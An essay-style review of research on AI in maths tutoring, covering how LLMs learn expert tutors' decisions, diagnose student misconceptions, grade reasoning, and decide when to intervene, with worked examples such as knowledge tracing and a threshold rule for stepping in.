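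The researchers assembled 700 conversations, along with experts' decisions and replies, and tested whether the three-step model improved LLMs' replies. Other teachers, who didn't know where each reply came from, rated it against the novice tutor's original from -2 (much worse) to 2 (much better) on usefulness, care, how human it sounded and whether they would prefer to use it. The experts' replies averaged 1.02. Replies from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, averaged 0.51 without any decisions, 0.83 when it was given the expert's three decisions, and 0.26 when it was given random ones.

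The experts' decisions therefore closed a little over three-fifths of the gap between GPT-4 and the experts, which suggests that the teachers had put part of their judgment into words. The rest of the gap might come from know-how that the three steps left out, or GPT-4 might have written clumsier sentences. GPT-4 did just as well, at 0.84, when it chose its own options from the menus, so it seems to have benefited mostly from having to choose a diagnosis and a plan before it replied, as long as they fitted the mistake.

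One child in the study thought that 15 − 6 was 11. The novice tutor wrote, "That was a good effort." The expert counted down six numbers from 15 to reach 9. GPT-4, with no decisions to guide it, responded that 11 was correct. Current models rarely get such simple arithmetic wrong, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The method has stayed more relevant, and Stanford researchers later built on it for Tutor CoPilot, the assistant for human tutors.

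### A language model explains them instead

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used the same conversations to test whether a machine could find know-how that the four teachers hadn't expressed. They gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 320 conversations, the most it could take in at once. Each contained a student's mistake, the novice's reply and an expert's reply. They then asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of decisions.

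GPT-4o wrote a guide with eight steps for the tutor: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check for understanding and end with encouragement. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o write one guide without seeing any conversations and a three-step guide based on the conversations.

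In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 mistakes it hadn't seen before. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second experiment, people who had never tutored maths read one of the guides, or none, and each wrote replies to five mistakes. After exclusions, each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring. The "expert-novice gap" is the score of an expert's reply minus the score of a novice's reply to the same mistake.

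| Guide | GPT-4o's replies, compared with no guide | Expert-novice gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Experts' own three-step model | +0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's guide, no conversations | +0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from conversations | +0.716 | −0.088 |
| GPT-4o's guide, from conversations, three steps only | +0.623 | 0.463 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the eight-step guide from the conversations than with the experts' own account, and 0.675 points higher than the replies the experts had written. Novices who read this guide scored very slightly higher than the experts on average. The uncertainty ranges from 0.78 points ahead to 0.61 behind, so the result doesn't establish that they were as good as the experts, but their gap was clearly smaller than that of novices who read the experts' account.

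Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the experts apparently knew things that they hadn't told the interviewers. That may be right, but most of what GPT-4o added seems to be about tone. The gain of 0.246 is the average of 0.448 for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness, and the gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among the novices, too, the guide from the conversations beat the experts' account clearly on caring but not on usefulness. About 60% of the replies from novices with this guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", against about 40% from novices with the guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations. Offering such praise doesn't take much expertise, and the tutor who answered 15 − 6 = 11 with "That was a good effort" was already doing it.

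General advice on tutoring also worked well. When GPT-4o followed tips on correcting students from a college's tutor-training page or a university teaching centre, its replies scored about as high overall as with the guide from the 320 conversations. The guide pulled ahead overall only when the researchers repeated the process with 420 conversations. But it beat both sets of tips on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, which is the study's best evidence that GPT-4o learned something specific about teaching maths beyond politeness.

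A model may not need these particular conversations. Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Both gave replies of similar quality whether or not they had the conversations when they wrote their guides. Their training may already have covered most of what they could learn from the conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gave no better replies with any of the guides it wrote.

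The finding that GPT-4o's replies beat the experts' needs more caution. GPT-4o scored the experts' replies only about 0.04 points higher than its own replies written without a guide. In Wang and colleagues' study, human teachers judged the replies and rated the experts' far above those of an unguided GPT-4. GPT-4o is a better model than GPT-4, which could explain some of the difference. Cho and colleagues also changed the marking criteria, adding to the definition of usefulness that a good reply should lead students to correct themselves instead of giving them the answer. The experts had been asked only for useful and caring replies, under a definition without that rule, and the expert who counted down from 15 to 9 gave the answer.

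To check the scoring, eight people who had tutored maths rated 40 of the replies. Their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on usefulness (0.54). Scoring the replies with Grok, a model from another company, xAI, gave similar results. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o was just favouring its own style, although different LLMs may well favour similar styles. The result would be more convincing if a large group of teachers had compared the experts' replies with GPT-4o's directly.

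Even a much better guide would not fully specify a teacher's judgment. The first of the eight steps is to read the student's response carefully and identify the specific mistake. Reading that won't teach someone to tell a slip from a misconception. The guide helps a reader who already has some skill, and GPT-4o got most of its skill from training on text before it saw the guide. Han may therefore be right that nobody can write down everything a good teacher knows, but a machine may not need all of it written down.

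Both studies covered only single typed replies to young children's maths mistakes, and no child read the new replies. In Han's terms, the researchers measured adaptive responses but not support for learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that students and teachers may disagree about which replies are useful or caring. A simple next step would be to show the replies to children who had made the same mistakes and see how many could solve a similar problem the next day.

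The conversations also leave out the important decision to wait before responding to a mistake. Wang and colleagues found the conversations by searching for stock phrases tutors used to mark an answer wrong, so the tutor in every example responded straight away. The list of strategies doesn't include waiting either. An LLM could learn from all 700 conversations without encountering an expert who kept quiet because a student like Owen was about to notice the mistake himself.

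## Reading a student's reasoning

Whether a teacher should wait for a student to notice a mistake depends partly on what caused it. The teacher has to infer the cause from the student's answer, working and talk, and several explanations may fit the same evidence.

Suppose a child writes 50 − 23 = 33. She may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. She may believe that taking 3 from 0 leaves 3. Or she may know how to borrow and have slipped. Asking her to solve 63 − 29 can help distinguish the first two explanations. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will write 46, but a child whose only trouble is with zeros will correctly write 34. Diagnosing an error therefore involves choosing what to ask next as well as interpreting what the student has already written.

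Han accepts that AI systems are reliable when there is a clear standard of correctness, but says they are unreliable when they have to interpret why a student gave a particular response. Researchers have been trying to get computers to interpret students' responses since the 1970s, so there is a long record to compare with Han's claim.

### A catalogue of wrong procedures

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) set out to explain why a student makes a mistake instead of just identifying it. Their program, BUGGY, represented arithmetic as a network of small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column. They described a student's misconception as a "bug", a small change to the correct procedure.

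Ben Zeev gives 63 − 29 = 46 as an example of the "smaller-from-larger" bug. In the units column, the student should borrow a ten and take 9 from 13, which leaves 4. Instead he takes 3 from 9 and writes 6. He then takes 2 from 6 in the tens column and writes 4. The same bug turns 52 − 17 into 45 instead of 35. But it gives the correct answer to 68 − 25, because neither column needs borrowing. A worksheet of such problems would not reveal the bug.

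People can find bugs hard to spot too. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. In a word problem that required adding 2,975 miles and 1,828 miles, he got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. The researchers admit that they also thought he was erratic until they found the bug.

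In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) set a strict standard for this kind of diagnosis. They said a student had a bug only if they could predict, across a whole test, which problems he would get wrong and the exact digits of his wrong answers. By then BUGGY and its successor had analysed the work of thousands of students, and few new subtraction bugs were turning up.

*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that, even with the catalogue, programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. A child who guesses, slips often or changes method halfway through a test may not be following any single procedure that a program could find. Brown and VanLehn themselves came to think that many bugs start as improvisations, as when a student who has never learned how to borrow from a zero gets stuck and invents a way to keep going. If they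 are right, the same student might well invent a different method the next week.

The catalogue also couldn't explain where bugs came from. In a related chapter, Brown and VanLehn call it an "extensional, ad hoc theory", meaning that it explained each student's errors only as a combination of bugs already on the list. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues point out that building a system like this first requires a thorough analysis of errors in the subject. That is feasible for subtraction, where a student can do only so many things with two columns of digits, but much harder for a history essay. And a bug describes what a student does, but as with Owen's 2/7, that is not always enough to tell what he believes.

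LLMs can learn from examples of students' errors, but only if the examples include the students' working. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small LLMs to reproduce common mistakes in algebra. The models learned the mistakes from step-by-step solutions but not from wrong final answers, however many they saw, because an answer alone doesn't show where the student went wrong. Between 5 and 80 examples of each misconception, roughly what a classroom could supply, were too few. Liu and colleagues therefore generated their examples with a program built from lists of wrong rules that earlier researchers had compiled by hand.

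### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A student can also reach a correct answer by a wrong rule. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer is −3. That is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. A program that checks only answers would mark the first problem right and leave the wrong rule uncorrected.

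The researchers used 20,964 responses to 15 maths questions from Eedi, an online platform for schools. Each included the student's answer and a written explanation. Expert raters had judged 60% of the responses correct with sound reasoning and 38% wrong with a clear misconception. In the remaining 2%, or 343 responses, the answer was correct but the reasoning was flawed.

Imran and Bulathwela tested five models on 61 of these 343 responses, and measured false alarms on a separate sample. Two of the models, T5 and BERT, were small language models that they had trained on other Eedi responses. The other three were general-purpose LLMs, which they used without further training.

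| Model | Flawed reasoning caught, when the answer was correct | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 57% | 5% |
| BERT | 54% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 45% |

The smallest Llama model caught as much flawed reasoning as Google's Gemini, but it also flagged nearly half of the sound reasoning, so its flags were of little use. T5 and BERT recognised at least 98% of wrong answers, which suggests they had mostly learned to check the answer. The figures are rough because there were only 61 cases. Gemini's true rate could plausibly be from 72% to 91%, but its lead over T5 is too large to attribute to chance.

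Gemini's result also depended on its instructions, which included an explicit warning about correct answers with flawed reasoning. With a prompt based on earlier research, the detection rate was only 59%. Giving Gemini more time to think did not help and slightly lowered its overall accuracy. Newer models may well do better, but a school would still need to know whether its software's designers had included such a warning.

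Flawed reasoning behind correct answers is rare, so even a detector that catches 84% of cases can raise more false alarms than real ones. Of 1,000 responses like those in the dataset, about 16 would reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and Gemini would catch about 13 of them. If it wrongly flagged 6% of the other 984, it would raise about 59 false alarms, or 4.4 for each real case it caught. Imran and Bulathwela report a figure of 4.3 and conclude that such screening is not viable on its own.

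This calculation somewhat overstates the problem. The researchers measured the 6% false-alarm rate on correct answers with sound reasoning, but most of the other responses are wrong answers that contain a misconception, so flagging them would not be a false alarm. If the program screened only correct answers, it would raise about 36 false alarms per 1,000 responses, or 2.7 for each real case. In a class of thirty students who each answered ten questions, it would make about four correct flags and eleven false ones.

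Whether eleven is too many depends on what the program does next. Telling eleven students they have misunderstood something they understand could do real harm. Asking them to try (−5) − (−8) would take each of them less than a minute, and their answers would clear up many of the false alarms. Imran and Bulathwela also suggest that asking follow-up questions is more practical than sorting students by whether they have a misconception.

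People who write questions can prevent much of the problem. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases. One was (−8) − (−5). The other asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15, where some students notice that 9 − 3 = 6 and get the right answer without understanding proportion. Almost nobody got 2y = 24 right for the wrong reason. If the first question had been (−5) − (−8), students using the wrong rule would have missed it, and even the small models would probably have detected the error.

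If those two questions used better numbers and no longer produced any such cases, fewer than 5 responses in 1,000 would still be right for the wrong reasons. Automatic screening would then be harder to justify, because the same program would raise about nine false alarms for each real case, up from 2.7.

The study does not show how often busy teachers make the same mistake, because Imran and Bulathwela treated the expert raters' labels as correct and tested only the machines. A teacher marking thirty books in an evening may well tick −3 without examining the reasoning behind it.

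### What a conversation adds

A teacher can ask a student how they got an answer. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could identify students' misconceptions from such conversations. They collected 922 typed conversations between students and human tutors. The tutors had labelled the misconceptions with 546 different descriptions, most of which appeared only once.

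When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a conversation and all 546 descriptions, it was poor at picking the right one. Keyword matching put the right description first more often. A three-stage method worked better than either. An LLM wrote a description of the misconception, a search program found the most similar descriptions on the list, and an LLM ranked those. After some extra training, a much smaller model outperformed Claude at this.

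Some of the apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of the same evidence. One student had chosen 14 as the value of 7². The tutor concluded that the student had confused squaring with doubling, while the model concluded that the student had multiplied the base by the exponent. Both explanations fit, since each gives 7 × 2 = 14. Asking for 7³ might have separated them, because a student who multiplies by the exponent would write 21. But the tutor explained that 7² means 7 × 7, got the answer 49 and ended the conversation without asking how the student had reached 14, so even a skilled reader couldn't tell from the conversation which explanation was right.

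The test also left out some of the harder cases, because Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which the tutor thought the student was at least 75% likely to hold the misconception.

Experts often misjudge beginners even when they listen to them. They tend to overlook misconceptions and overestimate what beginners already know, which psychologists call the expert blind spot. LLMs may have a similar blind spot, perhaps because so much of their training text is polished explanations by people who understand the subject.

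In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) studied recordings of ten students who said what they were thinking as they worked through chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to continue the students' remarks as a novice would. Its continuations were longer and tidier than the students' own. When one student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 reconstructed the whole problem and solved it.

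GPT-4.1 also estimated how likely the student was to get the next step right. The students got about 36% of the steps right, but GPT-4.1's estimates averaged 69% when it was given only the student's last remark, and 83% when it was also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the feedback they had received. It overestimated by less when it had to answer yes or no, but it was barely better than chance at telling which steps a student would get right.

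This study was small and used an older model with very simple instructions. Imitating a confused student is also a different skill from recognising what confused them, and many good teachers would probably be bad at improvising a beginner's half-finished sentences. The overestimates are more worrying, because an AI tutor that predicts students will succeed at 83% of the steps when they manage 36% is likely to move on too soon.

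### Tests with simulated students

Simulated beginners are tidy, which is a particular problem for researchers who use them to test AI tutors. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) had five small LLMs tutor another LLM, which played a student with a specific misconception. After five turns, the simulated student attempted a new problem. The researchers then scored the same 2,250 conversations in different ways.

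The tutors succeeded 42.1% of the time when the student's final answer had to match the correct one exactly, and 81.3% of the time when another LLM judged whether the student had understood. The scoring method made far more difference than the tutor or teaching strategy. In about a quarter of the cases where the two methods disagreed, the exact match had failed to recognise a correct number. In the rest, the judge gave credit for a paraphrase or for sound reasoning without the right number.

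On 100 of the clearer conversations, three human raters, by majority vote, counted 88% as successes, close to the LLM judge's 89% and far above the 52% from exact matching. But the raters agreed with one another only moderately. So a claim that an AI tutor corrects four out of five misconceptions means little unless the researchers explain how they decided that a misconception was gone.

Lee and colleagues also found that noticing a mistake and explaining it were quite separate abilities. Of the five models, Mistral-7B was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones but the worst at diagnosis. With its best prompt, it picked the correct misconception from a list of 55 only 25.5% of the time. The best model at diagnosis, Qwen3.5-9B, did so 54.5% of the time.

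In their oddest result, 76.6% of the simulated students solved the new problem when the tutor received the correct diagnosis, and 80.8% did when it received a deliberately wrong one, a difference small enough to be chance. Taken at face value, this would mean that teachers needn't work out what a student is thinking, at least if they explain the topic well.

There are good reasons to treat this result with caution. The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, and the wrong diagnosis was always of the same broad type as the right one. The simulated students may also have recovered after any sensible explanation, which real children do not. Liu and colleagues cite research on real classrooms in which teachers who knew more about their students' misconceptions got better results, even after accounting for how well the teachers knew the subject. Lee and colleagues used simulated students partly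 because deliberately giving real students a tutor with the wrong diagnosis would be irresponsible.

### Marking the reasoning

Han claims that automated graders undervalue reasonable inference in student work and sometimes reward answers that are well organised but shallow. The claim rests mainly on a study by Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, which did not involve student work. The researchers interviewed eight maths teachers, had five LLMs write one-sentence interpretations of what the teachers said, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate the interpretations. Trained people rated 60 of them.

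When somebody in an interview exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", an LLM interpreted this as astonishment. Human raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it the equivalent of 2 because it added information that was "not explicitly stated". In another case, Claude gave full marks to an interpretation that people thought was weak.

These examples show that an LLM can read too literally. But Han and colleagues chose them because the disagreements were so large, and the human raters often disagreed with one another too. Interpreting an exclamation is also very different from marking a fourteen-year-old's physics.

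Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, come closer to testing Han's claim on real students. German ninth-graders had explained why two astronauts whose radio has failed can't hear each other shout in space unless they press their helmets together. The reason is that sound can travel through the helmets but not through the vacuum. An expert had scored 116 explanations separately for understanding and for quality of language, ignoring spelling and punctuation.

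The researchers compared the scores for understanding with those from eleven automated systems, including two LLMs. All eleven were more likely to underestimate students who expressed themselves poorly. For each one-point drop in language quality on a five-point scale, the odds of an underestimate were about 1.3 to 3.9 times as high, though the link was not statistically significant for every system. This supports a version of Han's claim, since the systems missed sound ideas that students expressed unclearly. But physics teachers also miss such ideas, and Feser and Tschisgale used explanations first collected for research on how teachers assess them.

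Other studies find that LLMs are too generous about as often as they are too harsh. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) had 18 models, including DeepSeek's V4 models, score 1,000 student essays. Twelve of the models marked more harshly than people overall. Essays that people had given a 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, while essays that people had given a 1 got 2.15. The models undervalued the best work and overvalued the worst, as Han would expect. But a general tendency to avoid extreme scores would produce the same pattern, whether or not the best essays relied on inference. A school could partly correct for that tendency by stretching the scale.

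*RealMath-Eval* (2026) includes cases where an LLM gave real students too many marks in maths because their final answer was right or their method looked plausible. In two of them, the LLM correctly named the student's main error but didn't apply the marking guide strictly enough. That is much easier to fix than being unable to identify the error, and a teacher who read the LLM's comment could correct the mark at once.

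The newest models in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) were better at taking marks off for wrong reasoning, but they still graded inconsistently when a student's solution took an unusual route. Human graders also varied in how they marked such solutions, even though these are the ones where a student would most want the marker to follow the argument.

### Teachers and machines on the same work

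Teachers are less reliable judges of their students than critics of automation sometimes assume. Anna Südkamp, Johanna Kaiser and Jens Möller combined 75 studies in 2012 and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgments of their students' achievement and the students' test scores. Teachers have a fairly good idea of how their students are doing but make many mistakes. Judging achievement is also easier than diagnosing errors. Owen's teacher could correctly predict that he will fail Friday's test without knowing why he adds the denominators.

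Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, compared human and LLM comments on the same 3,041 answers by computer science students at a Spanish university. The three LLMs gave marks that agreed fairly well with the human ones, but their comments were much less diagnostic. Human comments pointed to a misconception 15% of the time, against 5% to 7% for the LLMs. On the weakest answers, the human figure rose to 31.5%, while the LLMs stayed at 5% to 7%. The LLMs mostly listed what the student had left out and suggested improvements.

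This is the most direct evidence here that teachers are better at diagnosis, but the comparison was not quite fair to the models. Two of the three models were lightweight, and the models' comments averaged 23 to 28 words, against 59 for the human comments. Zhao and colleagues counted misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect" and "confused", so they would have missed any that a model described in other terms. They also didn't test whether students really had the misconceptions that the humans or models pointed out.

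The LLMs also scored each answer separately for accuracy, reasoning and use of terms, but the three scores rose and fell almost together, so they contained little more information than a single mark. A teacher who saw a low score for reasoning and a slightly higher one for terminology could easily read too much into the difference.

On marks alone, automated graders can now match people more closely than people match each other. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) used computer vision exams from 570 students, each graded by two people. The two marks differed by 2.61 points out of 35 on average, while the best automated grader was off by 1.64. But that grader was the best of 171 combinations of model and set-up, and others failed badly. A short instruction to be a strict grader made 14 of 17 freely available models wrong by 8 points or more, and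 three of them stopped grading. Two sentences about withholding credit caused these failures, one of which was "never give partial credit". A human grader might think that instruction unfair but could still mark the exam.

LLMs may be more useful for finding out what a whole class has misunderstood. For *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) gave LLMs the quiz questions, most common wrong answers and lecture transcripts from online courses for medical students. Experts rated the LLMs' descriptions of the misconceptions as excellent. The paper also cites an earlier study in which GPT-4's explanations of common wrong answers in school maths and science corresponded well with those of experienced science teachers. Such a summary would help someone plan a lesson, but it wouldn't tell Owen's teacher what to say to him.

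None of these studies gave teachers and LLMs the same test of diagnosis and then checked their conclusions against what the students did next. Brown and VanLehn's old standard would work well for this. Researchers could give teachers and LLMs the same few pages of a student's work, ask them to predict the student's exact answers to the next ten questions, including the wrong ones, and count who was right more often. They could run the test once with strangers' work and once with the teachers' own students, to measure how much a teacher gains from knowing the child. A last round could let both choose a question to ask the student before predicting.

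## Deciding when to step in and how much to help

Even if Owen's teacher knew exactly why he wrote 2/7, she would have to decide whether to say anything yet. Helping too early can replace useful effort, but a student who waits too long for help can get stuck. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in 2007, after reviewing experiments with Cognitive Tutors, a family of intelligent tutoring systems used in American schools. They called the balance between giving and withholding help an open problem.

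Advocates of direct teaching and of discovery learning have argued about the same balance for much longer. In *Assistance dilemma*, researchers at LearnLab, a Pittsburgh centre for the study of learning, predict that neither side will prove simply right. They want to identify the ways help can vary, then work out the best amount for a particular goal and level of knowledge.

On this view, researchers could eventually calculate when to help. Han sees it as a matter of judgment. Teachers have to decide "when to probe, when to wait, when to challenge, when to protect dignity" and weigh one student's needs against those of the class.

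### When struggling helps

Much of the evidence for waiting comes from Manu Kapur's research on productive failure, a lesson design in which students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it, and usually fail. The teacher then explains the standard method and compares it with their attempts. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, argue that the failed attempts show students what a solution has to achieve, so the explanation makes more sense to them.

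One of Kapur's experiments involved 133 ninth-graders at a public school in Singapore, who had four lessons on standard deviation. Some classes spent 40 minutes trying, without guidance, to invent a measure of how consistently three footballers had scored over 20 seasons. The groups averaged about six methods each, but none found the standard deviation or anything else that worked well. Their teacher then discussed their methods and taught them the standard deviation. In the other classes, the same teacher explained the formula first, using worked examples, and set the footballers problem afterwards.

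The students took a test the next day. Those who had struggled first calculated a standard deviation about as well as the others, but they were better at explaining why the formula works and at using the idea in a new kind of problem. The experiment compared whole classes, not individually assigned students, so the classes may have differed in other ways. Students who invented more methods also learned more, but stronger students may simply do more of both.

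A later review that combined 166 such comparisons, with more than 12,000 participants, supports the main result. Students who tried problems first did 0.36 SD better on understanding and on new kinds of problem, and the advantage was 0.58 SD in lessons that followed Kapur's design closely. They did no better on routine procedures. The results favoured teaching first for children in second to fifth grade. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students are better at judging their own attempts, and add that the lessons for younger children tended to follow the design less closely.

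This research gives Owen's teacher only a weak reason to leave him alone, because he is ten and practising a procedure that someone has presumably already taught him. Productive failure also only delays help. The students in Singapore all got a full explanation after 40 minutes, a time fixed in the lesson plan rather than chosen by a teacher watching each student. Kapur and Roll recommend using the method for three to five big ideas a semester. So part of the decision about when to help can be made during planning, and a script or program could carry out that part.

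### When practice goes nowhere

Many tutoring programs keep setting problems on a skill until the student masters it, which assumes that the student eventually will. In 2013 Joseph Beck and Yue Gong called practicing without reaching mastery "wheel-spinning", after a car stuck in mud. They counted three right answers in a row as mastery, and ten problems without mastery as wheel-spinning.

In *Considering the influence of prerequisite performance on wheel spinning*, Wan and Beck report that, by this measure, students were wheel-spinning on about 31% of the skills they practised in a Cognitive Tutor for algebra and 38% in ASSISTments, an online maths platform. The figures are uncertain because many students stopped before their tenth problem. Depending on how many of them would have succeeded, the share in ASSISTments could be from 8% to 45%. But students who hadn't mastered a skill after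 ten problems rarely did so later. In one large set of ASSISTments records, after ten problems students had mastered 55% of the skills they attempted, and after another twenty they had mastered only 4% more.

Wan and Beck suspected that students got stuck because they lacked background knowledge. They gave the example of 1/3 + 1/4, which is very hard for a student who doesn't understand equivalent fractions. Among students in the bottom fifth for background knowledge, 50% were wheel-spinning on the new skill, compared with 10% of those in the top fifth.

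If missing knowledge causes the trouble, Owen may need a lesson on equivalent fractions more than another hint about adding fractions. But Wan and Beck's predictions were about as good when they replaced the background skills with two skills picked at random. A student who is weak on equivalent fractions may simply find most of maths hard. Adding background knowledge also did very little to improve predictions based on the student's earlier answers, speed and use of hints.

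Detecting wheel-spinning seems easier than knowing what to do about it. Later programs needed only a student's first three problems on a skill to start predicting whether the student would get stuck or persist and succeed. That prediction is of little use if the program can only set a fourth problem. The program needs another way to teach the idea, or a teacher it can alert.

### Putting numbers on the decision

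Intelligent tutoring systems often use a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing to estimate what a student knows. The program starts with a probability that the student has a skill and revises it after each answer. It allows for slips, when a student who has the skill gets the problem wrong, and for lucky guesses, when one who lacks it gets the problem right.

Suppose the program thinks there is a 40% chance that Owen can add fractions with different denominators. It assumes that students with the skill slip 10% of the time and that students without it guess correctly 20% of the time. Among 100 students like Owen, it would expect these results:

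| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students with the skill | 36 | 4 |
| 60 students without it | 12 | 48 |
| Share of this column with the skill | 75% | 8% |

After a right answer, the probability that Owen has the skill is 36 out of 48, or 75%. After a wrong one, it is 4 out of 52, or about 8%. Programs then usually raise the estimate to allow for learning from the problem itself. If one in ten students without the skill learns it from each problem, the 75% rises to about 78% and the 8% to about 17%. Designers often treat 95% as mastery. With these numbers, Owen would need three right answers in a row to reach it, the same number that Beck and Gong's simpler rule requires.

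The program also needs a rule for acting on its estimates. Suppose stepping in adds 3 points of learning if Owen is stuck and subtracts 1 point if he isn't, because it interrupts useful work. If the chance that he is stuck is *p*, the expected benefit of stepping in is 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is more than 25%. A teacher who followed this rule would often interrupt students who were doing fine, because failing to help a stuck student loses three times as much learning as an unnecessary interruption.

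A student who lacks a skill isn't necessarily stuck. Owen got his sum wrong, so there is a 92% chance that he lacks the skill, but the 25% threshold for stepping in applies to the chance that he is stuck. Suppose that three-quarters of the students who lack the skill would notice the error during the next two sums, and that those who have it would all correct their slips. The chance that Owen is stuck is then 23%, and his teacher should wait. If only half of those who lack it would notice, the chance is 46%, and she should step in. Knowledge tracing doesn't estimate the share who would notice. To estimate it, researchers would have to leave some students alone and record how many recovered.

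Somebody also has to choose the 3 and the 1. The threshold rises to 50% if an interruption does as much harm as a rescue does good, and to 75% if it does three times as much. Two teachers who agree on every probability could still act differently if one cares most about Friday's test and the other about whether Owen learns to check his own work.

When a teacher with thirty students helps Owen, she gives up whatever she would have done for Farah in that time. Busy teachers leave many students to struggle for this reason alone. An AI tutor with one student is always free, so it waits before helping only if its designers build that in.

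The threshold rule treats the decision as a single choice, but a teacher can wait a minute and look again, or ask a question to find out more. A more general model is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means the program can't see the student's true state, such as what he understands and whether he is stuck. "Markov" means this state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next.

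The designer lists the student's possible states, the actions the program can take and the signs it can detect, such as answers and pauses. The designer also estimates how each action tends to change the student's state and how likely each sign is in each state, and assigns values to the results. The program keeps a probability for every state, updates it as in the table, and picks the actions with the highest expected total value over a whole lesson or year. It might give Owen 1/2 + 1/2 only because his answer would improve its later choices. The calculations become enormous when there are many possible states, so designers use approximations.

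A machine can therefore decide when to help without knowing exactly what a student is thinking. The method is designed for decisions made with incomplete information, so it doesn't need the complete model of a student's mind that Han's argument seems to require. But it does need good signs of what the student is thinking or feeling. A program that records only right and wrong answers can't distinguish between Owen thinking hard and Owen staring out of the window. It will also protect his dignity only if its designers have given dignity a value and found some sign that he is embarrassed.

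The hardest problem may be how long it takes to find out whether waiting was right. If it was, the benefit might appear months later, when Owen checks an answer without being told to. His next answer arrives within seconds, so it is much easier to design a program to improve that. Teachers have a similar difficulty because they never see what would have happened if they had waited. Software with thousands of students could vary the wait at random and compare results at the end of the year, which no teacher could do alone.

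### Tutors that wait to be asked

Most chat tutors reply only when someone writes to them, so the student has to decide when to get help. Aleven and colleagues concluded in a review, cited in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), that students often fail to ask for help when they need it. Others use help to avoid thinking, for example by requesting hints until the answer appears. A tutor therefore can't rely on requests to identify which students need help.

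A student also has to realise that something is wrong before asking for help. Owen has written 2/7 and thinks he has finished, so a tutor that waits for him to ask could go the whole lesson without helping him.

The technology doesn't require this. Software around an LLM could prompt it after three minutes of silence, and older tutoring systems have tried to detect unproductive struggle from students' activity and loss of attention from their gaze. One of the tutors in *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* can see a student's written work and speak first. It could in principle notice 2/7 as Owen writes it, and would then have to make the same decision as his teacher.

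LLMs that can offer help unprompted tend to offer it too soon. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) had an LLM play a student working on maths problems, faulty computer code and brain teasers. Other LLMs acted as teachers, following the student's reasoning as it developed and choosing whether to interrupt. They interrupted early and often, even when the student would have reached the right answer without them. People given the same role on the brain teasers stepped in later, but they too sometimes interrupted a student who would have succeeded.

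Under the threshold rule, interrupting often can be reasonable. The simulated student solved about 70% of the maths problems unaided. Using the earlier values, a teacher who interrupted on all of 100 problems would gain 90 points on the 30 where the student needed help and lose 70 on the others. The net gain of 20 is better than never helping. A teacher who could tell which 30 problems needed help would gain all 90 points, so most of the possible benefit comes from better information. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, teachers stepped in less often when they had full information.

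This calculation is probably too favorable to the LLMs, because it assumes that each well-timed interruption produces lasting learning. In the study, interruptions helped moderately with the current problem but did not reliably help the student with new ones. If the gain is closer to 1 than to 3, the teacher should step in only when the student is more likely than not to be stuck.

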